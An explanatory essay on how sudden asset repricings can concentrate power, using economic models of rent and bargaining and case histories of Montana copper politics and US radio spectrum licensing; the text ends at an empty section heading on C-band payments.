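# Sudden repricing of assets as a route to concentrated power

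## What a sudden repricing is and how it can lead to power

A sudden repricing is a large, fast change in what an existing asset is worth. For example, an ore deposit or a licence may be the same as it was a year ago, but buyers will now pay several times as much for it. Most repricings matter to few people beyond the owners and their customers, but some have made a few individuals rich enough to sway a legislature, or allowed a government to rule without needing its citizens' money. Copper, radio frequencies, oil and rare earth metals have all been suddenly repriced. In the AI economy, the candidates are memory chips, AI chips for rent, the researchers who build AI models, and the text and images used to train the models.

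### Assets, rents and windfalls

The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international standard on national accounts, defines an asset as a store of value that brings its owner one or more benefits from being held or used over time. Land, machines and shares all fit this definition. A scarce skill fits less well, because an engineer can hire out her knowledge of chip design but cannot sell it, and she takes it with her when she leaves a job.

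An asset's value can change even when nobody buys, sells or makes anything. The UN Statistics Division's draft classes the effect of price changes as "other flows", along with losses from natural disasters, and in a further chapter the Division records the resulting holding gains in a separate revaluation account. A windfall is a gain from holding an asset when its price jumps, rather than from producing more or better. In practice, a gain is often part windfall and part earned. Someone who bought a mine because she had worked out that demand would rise earned part of her gain through judgement, and someone who sinks new shafts after the price has risen earns part of his through work.

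*Economic Rent*, an entry in the reference work Regulation Body of Knowledge, defines rent as what a factor of production earns above the amount needed to keep it in its present use. A field that earns 50 a year growing one crop and would earn 40 growing the next best crop yields a rent of 10. A mineral deposit usually has no other use, so everything it earns above the cost of extraction (which includes a normal return on the equipment) is rent.

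### What sets the price

Buyers price an asset by the rents they expect from it. They count later money for less, because they could have invested elsewhere in the meantime, and so they mark down each future year's rent by a discount rate, r:

P = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rents expected in the coming years. If the rent stays at R forever, the sum simplifies to P = R/r, where r is the return on comparable investments. An asset that pays 10 a year sells for 100 when r is 10%.

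Suppose someone finds a possible new use for it. If the use works out, the asset will pay 50 a year; if not, it goes on paying 10. While buyers give the new use a 20% chance, they expect 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 a year, and the price is 180. Then a good trial persuades them that the chance is 80%. The expected rent becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42, and the price 420. Current income has not moved: the asset still pays 10. (The sum leaves out the wait before the new use arrives and any extra return that buyers want for bearing risk. Both would lower the two prices.)

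The owner is now 240 richer and can use that wealth at once by selling the asset, borrowing against it or buying other companies with shares in it. If the new use then fails, the price drops to 100 and whoever holds the asset that day takes the loss. An owner who sold half of it at 420 keeps the 210 from the sale. An owner can therefore gain the means to influence others years before the asset produces the income that was supposed to justify its price, even if that income never comes.

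### Four triggers

The simplest trigger is a new use, such as an invention that creates demand across a whole industry for a material few had wanted. The European Commission's accounting rules allow for this by having statisticians revalue mineral reserves upwards once better technology or a shift in relative prices makes them worth exploiting.

When a war, a flooded mine or an export ban cuts supply, the remaining sellers earn more economic rent. A large enough supplier can also cut supply on purpose. If it has nine tenths of the market and buyers have no alternative, it can gain more from the higher price than it loses on the tonnes it holds back. A producer with only a tenth of the market would mostly enrich its competitors by halving its output.

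A change in rights can also reprice an asset suddenly, even when technology and supply stay the same. For example, a field is priced as farmland until the council allows houses on it, which raises its value. Because officials could have refused permission, sold it or attached conditions, owners have a reason to lobby before the price moves as well as after.

A change in expectations alone can also trigger a repricing, as in the worked example. So can a change in the discount rate. At 5% instead of 10%, the asset that pays 10 a year for ever is worth 200 instead of 100. These triggers overlap a good deal. Traders who expect an export ban bid up the metal before shipments stop, so a supply cut usually affects the price first through expectations.

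### Why some windfalls fade

Whether a higher price lasts depends on the supply response, which is how much new supply the price brings and how long that takes. The English economist Alfred Marshall explained this with an imaginary commodity in his textbook *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. A few thousand meteoric stones, harder than diamonds, fall in one place, and people pick them all up at once. The stones can cut any material, and nobody can find more. Their owners earn a surplus that depends only on how urgently industry needs the stones and how many there are. Cost of production doesn't directly affect the surplus, because no amount of spending would produce another stone. Substitutes still limit what the stones are worth. As long as some of the stones do work that steel tools could do equally well, a stone cannot be worth much more than the tools that would replace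 it.

Marshall then supposes that the stones lie scattered over public land. People search until the likely find just repays the labour and capital, and in the long run the price settles at that level. In another version, the stones are brittle but can be replaced quickly, at a steady cost, from an inexhaustible store. A rise in demand then hardly moves the price, and a stone earns ordinary interest on what it cost. Most real assets lie somewhere between these cases. New supply takes years to arrive, and meanwhile the owners of the existing stock earn what Marshall called a quasi-rent. This income behaves like the rent of land over a short period, but over a period long enough for others to build, it is only the return needed to persuade people to invest.

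Dooley (1991), in *Marshall's Parable of the Meteoric Stones*, objects that the parable depends on special assumptions that Marshall did not fully explain. For example, the theory of rent requires a supply of land that cannot grow at all. The objection is a fair warning against sorting assets into fixed and reproducible, and it is more useful to ask how many years an asset's supply takes to adjust.

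Those years are worth a lot of money to the owner. If the new use in the earlier example succeeds, the asset pays 40 a year more than it used to. If competitors need three years to build enough capacity to wipe out that extra income, it is worth about 100 today. If they need ten years, it is worth about 246, and if they never manage it, 400. An owner therefore has a strong reason to lengthen the delay, for instance by buying up rival deposits or asking the government to keep newcomers out.

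### Shares of wealth

A tenfold gain gives its owner power over other people only if those people have not made the same gain. If every price in a country rises tenfold, nobody becomes richer relative to anyone else. *Neutral holding gains/losses (K.11.1)*, an entry in the European manual of national accounts, separates out the part of a gain that only keeps pace with the general price level. The rest is a real gain, and real gains "redistribute real purchasing power between sectors". The companion entry, *Real holding gains/losses (K.11.2)*, defines the real gain as the asset's old value multiplied by the difference between the growth of its own price and the growth of prices in general. If a holding worth 100 triples in price while general prices rise by 20%, the nominal gain is 200 and the real gain is 180.

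If an asset makes up 1% of all wealth and its price rises tenfold while all other prices stay the same, total wealth goes from 100 to 109 and the asset's share rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%. In general, if an asset's share of wealth is s and its price is multiplied by k, its new share is ks/(1 + (k − 1)s).

One family or ministry could do a great deal with a 9% share, but the same share spread over ten million pension savers gives none of them much influence. The size of the economy matters too. A fortune that is a tiny share of national wealth may be a tenth of the wealth of one province. If it rises tenfold while the province's other wealth stays the same, it becomes more than half of the province's total.

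### From money to power

Concentrated power is a small group's ability to make decisions for many others without effective checks. Many owners who receive a windfall never convert it into this kind of power. They buy houses, pay their taxes and leave the rest to their children. Those who do convert it can do so through several channels.

The most familiar way to turn sudden wealth into power is to buy politicians or newspapers. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) lists what some of the largest corporations had in 2015: public relations offices much larger than a US presidential campaign's headquarters, more lawyers than the US Justice Department, and enough money to capture most elected representatives through donations, lobbying and even bribes. The list doesn't show that any firm has actually bought a legislature. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) surveys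 such work and sums up the larger argument that money and political power feed each other. Market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to acquire political influence, which then protects its market power. A windfall probably strengthens the motive, since a gain that its owner did little to produce is an easy target for the tax authorities.

When the owner is a government, the windfall can replace taxes. A ruler who needs taxpayers' money has to let them earn it, and they can ask for something in return. A rentier state, which lives mainly on resource income, depends much less on taxpayers because it can pay for its police and subsidies with what it earns from sales abroad. The idea that such income weakens democracy, growth or peace is called the resource curse, and scholars have long disputed how far it is true.

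Withholding supply requires no money. Akimitsu, who measures how concentrated the supply of each input to AI is, starts from the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. If an input accounts for a thousandth of the cost and its price rises tenfold, the total rises by less than 1%. But a manufacturer who cannot get the input cannot make the product at any price. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts in chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary low-purity supply. This kind of leverage comes from the lack of other suppliers, so a cheap asset may give its owner as much of it as an expensive one, and a repricing may only reveal an existing dependence. New supply can also weaken the leverage. Akimitsu finds that the concentration is mostly in refining rather than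 in mineral deposits, so other countries could build refineries too.

An owner who expects a windfall to fade can use it to buy assets that will last. This route is easy to overlook because each purchase is ordinary, and it works best for buyers who move before prices adjust. MacAskill (2025), for example, worries in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that countries or companies ahead in AI might secure critical minerals or sites for power stations before others recognise their importance.

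Money also pays for armed force. Zingales notes that some corporations in 2015 had security forces to rival the best secret services but lacked the power to wage war. States have that power, and a jump in the price of an export can change a state's military balance with its neighbours.

### Why fast shifts are hard to bargain over

The people who stand to lose from a conversion can often see it coming, so one would expect them to strike a deal with the winner early. States also sometimes fail to strike a deal and fight instead, although war destroys things they could have divided between them. The political scientist James Fearon examined why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and one of his answers concerns promises.

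Suppose that country A is about to grow stronger than it was. There is always some lasting division of the disputed goods that both A and its neighbour B would prefer to a war. But once A has grown stronger it can demand more, B will have to give way, and both of them know this today. No court stands above them to hold A to its word. The most that A can do for B now is to let B have everything in dispute for one period, and in Fearon's model even that fails to prevent an attack if

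δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war now and from the next period on, c is B's cost of fighting, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. Roughly, B attacks when it expects A's chance of winning to rise a lot and the cost of fighting is small by comparison. B may attack even if it doesn't believe that A would ever invade, because it fears the peace that it would have to accept later. Fearon reads the war over Kuwait this way. In his account, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would then have had great bargaining leverage over a country that relied on oil.

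Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism drives preventive wars, surprise attacks and quarrels over territory that is itself a source of strength. It also appears in models of coups, long civil wars and politicians who try to stop their successors from changing a policy. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left to share after each side has received what it could get by force.

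If fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and both sides are patient, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of victory. If a war destroys a fifth of the total, Δ must exceed 25 percentage points to meet the condition. Suppose A's chance of winning goes from 30% to 40%. B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total from a war today, or 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% from waiting and then giving A just enough to keep the peace, so B waits. If A's chance instead jumps from 30% to 60%, waiting leaves B with only 52%, so B fights.

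A slower shift of the same size might not lead to war. Powell works through another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the side that receives it a little stronger. As long as strength grows smoothly, the two sides never fight. The weaker side makes one concession after another, and each leaves it exactly indifferent between conceding and going to war. This is not reassuring about power in general, because wealth could gradually be converted into influence in the same way, without resistance ever seeming worthwhile.

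These models are about states, factions and parties. Powell does not apply them to a newly rich mine owner, but the owner's position is similar. The owner would gladly promise to stay out of politics in return for keeping the mine. After some years of high rents, the owner may be able to buy enough influence in the legislature to break that promise. A government that foresees this has a reason to tax heavily or seize the mine early, even if that reduces output. Courts and constitutions make promises more believable within a country than between countries, unless the windfall is large enough to buy control of the courts.

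It is less clear how much real conflict the theory explains. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while it grows stronger, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while they were weak and rising. Fearon himself doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War on its own, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to run a risk that had other causes as well. He also describes how a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away part of what makes it stronger, which it may do purely in its own interest. After gaining territory, European powers sometimes did this by letting their rivals take some too.

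## Copper in Montana, from electrification to today

The first case begins in 1881, when Marcus Daly, an Irish immigrant, bought the Anaconda silver mine at Butte, in the territory of Montana, for $30,000. He and his partners, including the California mining investor George Hearst, were looking for silver, but a few hundred feet down Daly's miners struck a wide vein of rich copper ore. Luckily for them, a railway had just reached Butte, and in September 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan. Electric lighting needed copper wire, and telephone companies soon wanted it too, because it carries speech further than the iron wire they had first used. Within about ten years Butte was one of the world's great copper districts, and its leading mine owners, the "Copper Kings", were fighting over who would run the state.

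### The metal and the mines

Despite electrification, the price of copper fell for most of this period. Edelstein's *Copper*, a price history for the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives the average New York price per pound as 21.4 cents in 1880, 10.8 cents in 1885 and 9.5 cents in 1894. Other prices also fell in those years, but much more slowly. Even in 1907, after a strong recovery, copper sold for 20 cents, still less than in 1880.

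Demand grew quickly, but so did supply. The USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper* shows world output rising 79%, from 277,000 tonnes in 1890 to 495,000 in 1900, while the price went from 15.6 cents a pound to 16.2. Copper was therefore much closer to Marshall's stones scattered over public land than to his fixed handful.

The repriced asset was the right to dig in particular places. Suppose a hypothetical mine can produce 50 million pounds of copper a year at a full cost of 8 cents a pound, including smelting and freight. Even at the low price of 1885, it earns a rent of 2.8 cents a pound, or $1.4 million a year. If the ore lasts, the claim is worth $14 million at a 10% discount rate. Without the railway, the ore could not have reached buyers at that cost, and without electricity there would have been far fewer buyers. Daly earned some of his gain by exploring the vein and building a smelter.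 The owners of neighbouring silver claims that turned out to contain copper did less to earn theirs.

Two groups pushed up the price of copper by controlling supply. A French syndicate tried to buy up the world's copper in 1887, and the average price rose from 11.1 cents in 1886 to 16.8 in 1888. The syndicate collapsed early in 1889, and the average fell to 13.5 that year. In 1899, executives of Standard Oil formed the Amalgamated Copper Company, which took over Anaconda and tried to keep copper at about 17 cents. The average stayed above 16 for three years, then fell to 11.6 in 1902, when world output was 18% higher than in 1899. Nobody kept the price up for long, so the lasting fortunes came from digging a lot of copper cheaply. That took thousands of workers, and employing them later gave the company a hold over Montana that a high price alone would not have given it.

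### Buying a seat in the Senate

Daly's great rival, William A. Clark, mined gold from Montana's stream beds for two years, then became a merchant and banker before acquiring his mines at Butte. According to Voteview's biography, *CLARK, William Andrews (1839-1925)*, he also presided over Montana's constitutional conventions of 1884 and 1889. The 1889 constitution favored mine owners by taxing a mining claim at the price its first owner had paid the federal government, which was $5 an acre for a claim on a vein. The largest such claim covers about 20 acres, so a mine worth millions went onto the tax roll at about $100. The state could tax machinery and net proceeds separately, but the repriced asset itself was nearly exempt. Mine owners gained this protection openly, through a constitution that voters ratified.

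Clark also wanted to be a US senator. State legislatures still chose senators, so a candidate had to win over fewer than a hundred people. In the local history podcast *Butte, America's Story Episode 290*, Gibson explains that Democrats and anti-Anaconda Republicans urged Clark to run because Daly's company was quickly extending its control over Montana. Some of Clark's support therefore came from people who saw him as a check on another mine owner.

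When the legislature met in January 1899, State Senator Fred Whiteside showed its members $30,000 in cash and said Clark's agents had handed it out to buy votes. Daly had paid the same sum for the Anaconda. Clark's newspapers called the affair a conspiracy by Daly's side. The legislature then unseated Whiteside in a dispute over his own election, and at the end of the month it elected Clark, a Democrat, with the help of eleven Republicans.

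Clark's opponents petitioned the US Senate to remove him, and Daly helped to pay for their case. The hearings, recorded in the Senate Committee on Privileges and Elections' *Right and Title of William A. Clark to a Seat as Senator* (1900), ran from 5 January to 6 April 1900. Whiteside was an early witness. A newspaper report from the hearings, *Clark Bribery Investigation*, describes a lawyer questioning him and promising to recall him later to discredit his testimony. The committee also heard J. H. Geiger, the Republican who had taken Whiteside's seat. In another report, *The Clark Investigation*, a questioner asks Geiger whether he had once promised in a speech that nobody could buy his vote for a Democrat. Geiger answered that he had meant only that he could not be "handled".

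The committee decided against Clark, but he resigned on 15 May, before the full Senate could vote. His resignation speech bitterly attacked Daly, according to the press report *Senator Clark Resigns*. Montana's governor, who sided with Daly, was out of the state, and the acting governor, a friend of Clark's, immediately appointed Clark to the seat Clark had just vacated. Daly's friends called it trickery. The appointment failed because Clark never qualified for the seat under it, according to the biography in Infoplease's *William Andrews CLARK, Congress, MT (1839-1925)*. The legislature elected him again in 1901, and he served a full term, until 1907.

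Clark lost about a year in office because of the Senate's inquiry, but it couldn't take away his mines or stop him from seeking the seat again from the next legislature. The seat he had bought also gave him only one of ninety votes in the Senate. A mine owner had more to gain in Montana, where the legislature and the courts decided who owned the ore.

### The shutdown of 1903

Federal mining law allowed the owner of a claim where a vein surfaced to follow that vein underground, even beneath a neighbour's land. At Butte the veins twisted and split, so lawyers could keep disputing who owned which vein. F. Augustus Heinze, the youngest of the Copper Kings, built much of his business on such lawsuits, and a friendly judge in Butte regularly ruled for him. In October 1903 the judge decided two cases against Amalgamated, one of which threatened its right to hold the shares of a major subsidiary.

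Amalgamated responded by closing its mines, smelters and lumber mills across Montana just before winter. By the usual estimates, 15,000 people lost their jobs. The company refused to reopen unless the governor called a special session of the legislature to pass a law letting either side in a lawsuit have a judge replaced for bias. The governor gave in, the men went back to work, and the legislature passed the law in December.

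Here Amalgamated was withholding wages and didn't need to withhold copper from buyers. Copper averaged 13.2 cents a pound in 1903, well below its 1880 price, and other mines could supply them. Butte's miners had no other employer of that size. The threat worked because the company was such a large part of one state's economy, and a tax or a limit on political spending would not have changed that.

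The change in the law also weakened Heinze, the last serious rival, who sold most of his Butte interests to Amalgamated's side in 1906. Daly had died in 1900, and Clark sold his main Butte mines to Amalgamated in 1910. The combined business, which later took the Anaconda name, bought newspapers, including Clark's old paper in Butte. It came to own most of Montana's daily papers, including the leading ones in Butte, Helena, Missoula and Billings, and kept them until 1959, when it sold the chain to Lee Newspapers of Iowa. In later decades these papers were better known for avoiding awkward local subjects than for attacking the company's enemies. This kind of power is less visible than bribery and harder to measure, because nobody can count the stories that editors left out.

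### What copper money failed to get

Montanans often say that "the Company" ran their state. This is partly true of the years after 1906, but the mine owners also lost some important fights.

In 1894 Daly wanted Anaconda, the town he had built around his smelter, to become the state capital. Clark backed Helena, both men spent heavily, and Helena won by fewer than 2,000 votes. Daly kept Clark out of the Senate through most of the 1890s but could not stop the legislature from electing him in January 1899. In 1922 Montana voters elected Burton Wheeler, an open enemy of the company, to the US Senate. Joseph Dixon, elected governor in 1920, campaigned to make the mines pay more tax. The company's papers opposed him and he lost in 1924, but on the same day voters approved a new tax on the output of metal mines. The *Great Falls Tribune*, one of the state's largest dailies, was never one of the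 company's papers.

Most of these defeats came when the whole electorate voted on a single clear question. The company did better with small groups, such as legislators and editors. Dixon's defeat doesn't fit this pattern, and a handful of elections is too few to establish a rule. Still, the pattern is plausible, because paying fifty legislators is easier than paying fifty thousand voters.

Rivalry was a real check while it lasted. Daly's newspapers warned of bribery before the 1899 vote, and his money helped bring the case to Washington. Without a rich enemy, Clark would probably have kept his seat. But the rivalry also raised the price of a legislator's vote, since each side could assume the other was buying. And the rivalry depended on three men. Once they had died or sold, nobody inside the industry had a reason to expose the company, and the remaining checks were mostly the ballot initiative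 (a vote on a law proposed by citizens), the unions and federal politics.

### The ban of 1912 and its end

Montana's voters used the initiative in November 1912 to pass the Corrupt Practices Act, which banned corporations from paying to help or defeat a candidate. On the same ballot they approved a measure to let the people choose US senators. The Seventeenth Amendment extended direct election to the whole country in 1913. Accounts of the amendment often mention Clark's case, which was probably one of many causes. The House of Representatives had already voted for direct election in 1893, and deadlocked legislatures had repeatedly left Senate seats empty. The bribery scandal over the election of William Lorimer of Illinois was also much more recent when Congress approved the amendment in 1912.

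The corporate ban lasted almost a century. Then in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government may not stop corporations from spending their own money on political speech, as long as they act independently of candidates. The court reasoned that independent spending does not lead to corruption or the appearance of it. Montana's supreme court nevertheless upheld the 1912 law in December 2011. The majority retold the story of the Copper Kings at length and argued that Montana, unlike Congress, had shown why it needed a ban.

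In June 2012 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock*, in a short unsigned opinion issued without oral argument. The majority saw no serious doubt that *Citizens United* applied to state law. Justice Breyer wrote for the four dissenters that Montana's experience gave good reason to doubt that independent spending never corrupts. That history was a poor example of independent spending, however, because Clark's agents were accused of giving cash to legislators, which was a crime with or without the 1912 Act, and Amalgamated's shutdown involved no campaign spending.

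### The Montana Plan

The newest attempt, Initiative 194, prohibits incorporated entities from spending money to influence state, local or federal elections in Montana, and it avoids arguing about corruption. Its supporters call it the Montana Plan. Mabie (2026), in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, reports that voters approved it on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34%. Bolton (2026), in *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana*, attributes the state's repeated records for election spending largely to corporate money. McLaughlin (2026), in *How the Montana Plan Could Make “Citizens United” Irrelevant*, talked to a shop owner in Missoula who had learned about the copper years at school and felt that the state was repeating its worst mistakes.

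The legal idea comes in part from Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Moore argues that corporations have only the powers states give them, and that states have always kept the right to change those powers. On this view, Montana is declining to give corporations the power to spend on politics, rather than restricting their right to speak. Moore told Mabie, who writes for the *Montana Free Press*, that no court has ever ruled that a state must give corporations that power.

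A group of nonprofit corporations and the Montana Republican Party sued in federal court on election night. They call the measure a ban on an organisation's speech, and the party adds that it would lose corporate contributions it uses to support candidates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) makes much the same case against a similar law in Hawaii. The majority opinion in *Citizens United* gives Moore's opponents strong support. It considered the argument that states give corporations special advantages, such as limited liability, and answered that a state cannot demand the surrender of free speech in return. Moore can reply that withholding a power differs from making an advantage conditional on giving up speech, but a judge may well find no practical difference for a company that wants to buy an advertisement.

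Even if the courts uphold the measure, it would leave open some of the routes the Copper Kings took. It binds only corporations, so it would not have stopped Clark from spending his personal fortune. It also exempts news corporations (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*), and a newspaper chain was the company's most durable political asset. The measure would work best against a rich company that wants to pay for campaigns directly from its treasury. Leaders from dozens of other states have approached Moore's organisation about similar measures, so the ruling will matter to many newly rich industries, including AI.

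Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has refused to defend the initiative because he says it infringes free speech (O'Neil 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). On 20 November, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O’Brien 2026) reported that the group behind the initiative had asked to defend it in his place. The judge now hearing the case, Brian Morris, sat on Montana's supreme court in 2011 and joined the majority that upheld the old ban (O’Brien 2026, *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money*).

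Hawaii may get an answer first. In May 2026 its governor signed Act 11, the first state law of this type, and two federal lawsuits against it are before the same judge. Both were awaiting rulings on 13 November, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page by supporters of the law. Hawaii's law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and Montana's on 1 January 2027, unless a court blocks them.

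## Radio spectrum in the United States

Unlike the copper at Butte, a radio licence exists only because a government issues it. The licence lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies, within a set area and up to a set power. The government also promises to keep other transmitters off the band, and buyers are mostly paying for that promise. When two strong transmitters in one city use the same frequency, radios pick up a mixture of both, so permission to transmit is worth very little if everybody has it.

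Suppose a station with a frequency to itself earns an economic rent of $1 million a year, which makes its licence worth $10 million at a 10% discount rate. If a newcomer starts broadcasting on the same frequency, half the audience may hear only noise, and advertising may no longer cover the station's costs. The licence would then be worth nothing, although the station's mast would work as well as before.

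The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued licences to use radio frequencies since 1934, but American law does not let anyone own a frequency. Licences run for a fixed term, and the FCC can refuse to renew them. It rarely does, so buyers price licences almost as if they were permanent. The FCC can also change a licence's value by allowing a new kind of service on it or by opening other bands to competitors. The supply of usable spectrum is less fixed than that of Marshall's stones, because engineers keep finding ways to use higher frequencies and fit more users into the old ones, but most of the new supply reaches the market only when officials release it.

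### Free licences, 1912 to 1928

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce had to license any American who applied. This caused little trouble while most users were ships and amateurs. Regular commercial broadcasting began in 1920, and by the end of 1922 more than 500 stations were on the air. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, assigned them wavelengths and hours and generally protected whoever had come first. A newcomer in a crowded city had to buy an existing station or share time with one.

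The radio maker Zenith, which had only two hours a week on its assigned wavelength in Chicago, moved to one that Hoover had left to Canada. The government took Zenith to court, but a federal judge ruled in April 1926 that the 1912 Act gave Hoover no power to dictate a station's wavelength or hours. The Justice Department agreed, and on 9 July Hoover's department stopped enforcing its assignments. About 200 new stations opened over the next seven months, and many older ones raised their power or moved to better wavelengths.

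Judges began to decide who could use a frequency. In November 1926 a state court in Chicago ordered a newer station to keep away from the frequency of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, because WGN had built an audience there first. Congress acted quickly to keep such claims from becoming ownership. It required licensees to sign away any claim to a frequency, and in the Radio Act of February 1927 it directed a new Federal Radio Commission to choose among applicants in the "public interest".

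The Federal Radio Commission charged nothing for a licence. In 1928 it moved almost every station to a new frequency and kept 40 channels nearly free of interference at night, so that a powerful station on each could reach listeners several states away. It gave most of these channels to large commercial stations, many of them affiliates of the new national networks, NBC and CBS. Colleges often ended up with daytime hours or a shared frequency, and more than half of their stations were gone by 1930. The owner of a favoured station could later sell it, with official approval, for far more than its equipment had cost.

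### Why the licences were free

The usual justification for the 1927 design is interference. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1943, writing that "the radio spectrum is simply not large enough to accommodate everybody" (quoted in a Cato Institute article). Thomas Hazlett, a former FCC chief economist, rejects this history. In passages from his book reproduced in *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, he points out that the chaos lasted only from July 1926 to February 1927, after broadcasting had grown quickly for six years under first-come rights. He argues that Hoover "created a problem in order to solve it".

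In slides for a talk at the Hudson Institute (2015), Hazlett argues that regulators wanted influence over what stations broadcast and that existing stations wanted protection from new ones. Another Cato Institute article on his argument adds that major station owners supplied the "public interest" wording of the 1927 Act. Hoover's memoirs give this some support. A Hoover Institution review quotes him complaining that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made it hard to get a law passed.

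Blaming Hoover for the chaos probably goes too far. A court had ruled that he lacked the power he was using, and continuing to use it would have invited more lawsuits, though he could have pressed for an appeal. Local judges probably could not have sorted out hundreds of stations whose signals crossed state lines. Some members of Congress also had a reason to refuse private ownership of frequencies that was unrelated to interference or favours. They feared that a few companies would control how the whole country got its information.

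*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 2014) treats Congress's re-enactment of the whole 1927 law in 1934, after seven years of watching the commission at work, as evidence of what outcomes legislators intended, although legislatures also keep old laws out of habit. The need to prevent interference explains why somebody had to exclude some transmitters, but not why the licences were free, since an annual rent or an auction would have kept the frequencies just as clear. Hazlett's explanation, that regulators and incumbents both gained from free licences, better accounts for the lack of a price.

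### The networks and a congressman's station

Licence holders gained control of the news without having to bribe politicians. At the end of 1938, stations affiliated with the national networks used more than 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power, according to figures the Supreme Court repeated in 1943. The FCC then limited what networks could demand in their contracts with stations. NBC sued, lost, and sold one of its two networks, which became ABC.

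The FCC's 1952 channel plan limited the number of television networks by giving most cities three or fewer good commercial channels. A fourth network, DuMont, could not find enough stations and closed in 1956. In 1980 roughly 50 million people watched the evening news on ABC, CBS or NBC, and a few editors chose what nearly all of them saw.

It is harder to say how much power this gave the owners. From 1949 to 1987 the FCC required stations to air opposing views on controversial subjects, and the three networks competed with each other and with newspapers. Officials could also use licences to put pressure on broadcasters, a power Montana's governors never had over Anaconda's newspapers. In September 1972 President Nixon was recorded telling aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, some of his allies were challenging two of them in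 Florida. The *Post* kept both after an expensive fight.

Lyndon Johnson was already a congressman before his family's windfall from broadcasting in Austin, Texas. In 1943 his wife, Lady Bird, bought the radio station KTBC for $17,500, when it was losing money and could broadcast only by day. The FCC approved the purchase within weeks, and later that year it let the station move to a better frequency and broadcast around the clock. In 1945 it let the station increase its power fivefold. KTBC also became a CBS affiliate. In 1952 the Johnsons' company got the licence for the only good television channel the FCC had assigned to Austin, and it had no local competitor until 1965. The family sold the television station alone for about $9 million in the early 1970s.

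Johnson always maintained that the business was his wife's. His biographer Robert Caro has shown that he was closely involved in running it, but the evidence that he pressured the FCC is mostly circumstantial. He may not have needed to, since commissioners knew who he was and Congress set their budget. The station could also help his career legally, because a company that wanted his goodwill could buy advertising on it.

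### Coase, the lotteries and the first auctions

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that the government should sell frequencies. He began from the premise that almost everything valuable is scarce and that prices normally decide who gets it. In a passage quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he asked why a commission should decide whether the police, a taxi firm or a broadcaster uses a frequency. He thought the great variety of possible uses was a reason to rely on prices.

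Once the law defines what each holder may transmit, holders can trade frequencies despite the problem of interference. Suppose a frequency is worth $80,000 a year to a broadcaster and $50,000 to a taxi firm. If the taxi firm holds it, the broadcaster can offer $65,000 a year, and both are better off. If the broadcaster holds it, the taxi firm cannot offer enough. As long as bargaining costs little, the broadcaster ends up using the frequency either way, and the first assignment only determines who gets the money. A government that gives licences away may therefore hand a fortune to whoever it picks while doing little harm to how people eventually use the airwaves.

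Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) argue in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that owners charging a price can do the job that the government did by restricting uses. When Coase presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett gives four reasons why auctions then took so long, including the regulators' interest in influencing broadcasting.

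Until 1981 the FCC held hearings in which rival applicants' lawyers argued over whose plans would serve the public better. Mobile phones made this unworkable, because the FCC planned two cellular licences in each of more than 700 areas. It reserved one licence in each area for the local telephone company. It awarded the other by hearing in the largest cities and by lottery in most of the remaining areas. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who had paid a firm to fill in the forms and had no plan to build anything. In December 1989 a little-known group won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million.

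The lotteries were quick and gave applicants with political connections no advantage. But the public received nothing for the licences, and phone companies had to buy them up one at a time before they could offer service over a wide area. The US Commerce Department later estimated that the cellular licences the government had given away were worth about $46 billion.

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993. In the first, in July 1994, bidders paid $617 million for ten paging licences, and a much larger sale of mobile phone licences raised more than $7 billion the following March. The FCC took bids on all the licences in a sale at once, in repeated rounds, until nobody wanted to raise a bid. This let a company assembling a national network see what the licences were likely to cost and switch to cheaper ones. But in 1997 the FCC gave each television station a second channel for digital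 broadcasts at no charge. Estimates of what these channels would have fetched ranged from $11 billion to $70 billion.

### The C-band payments

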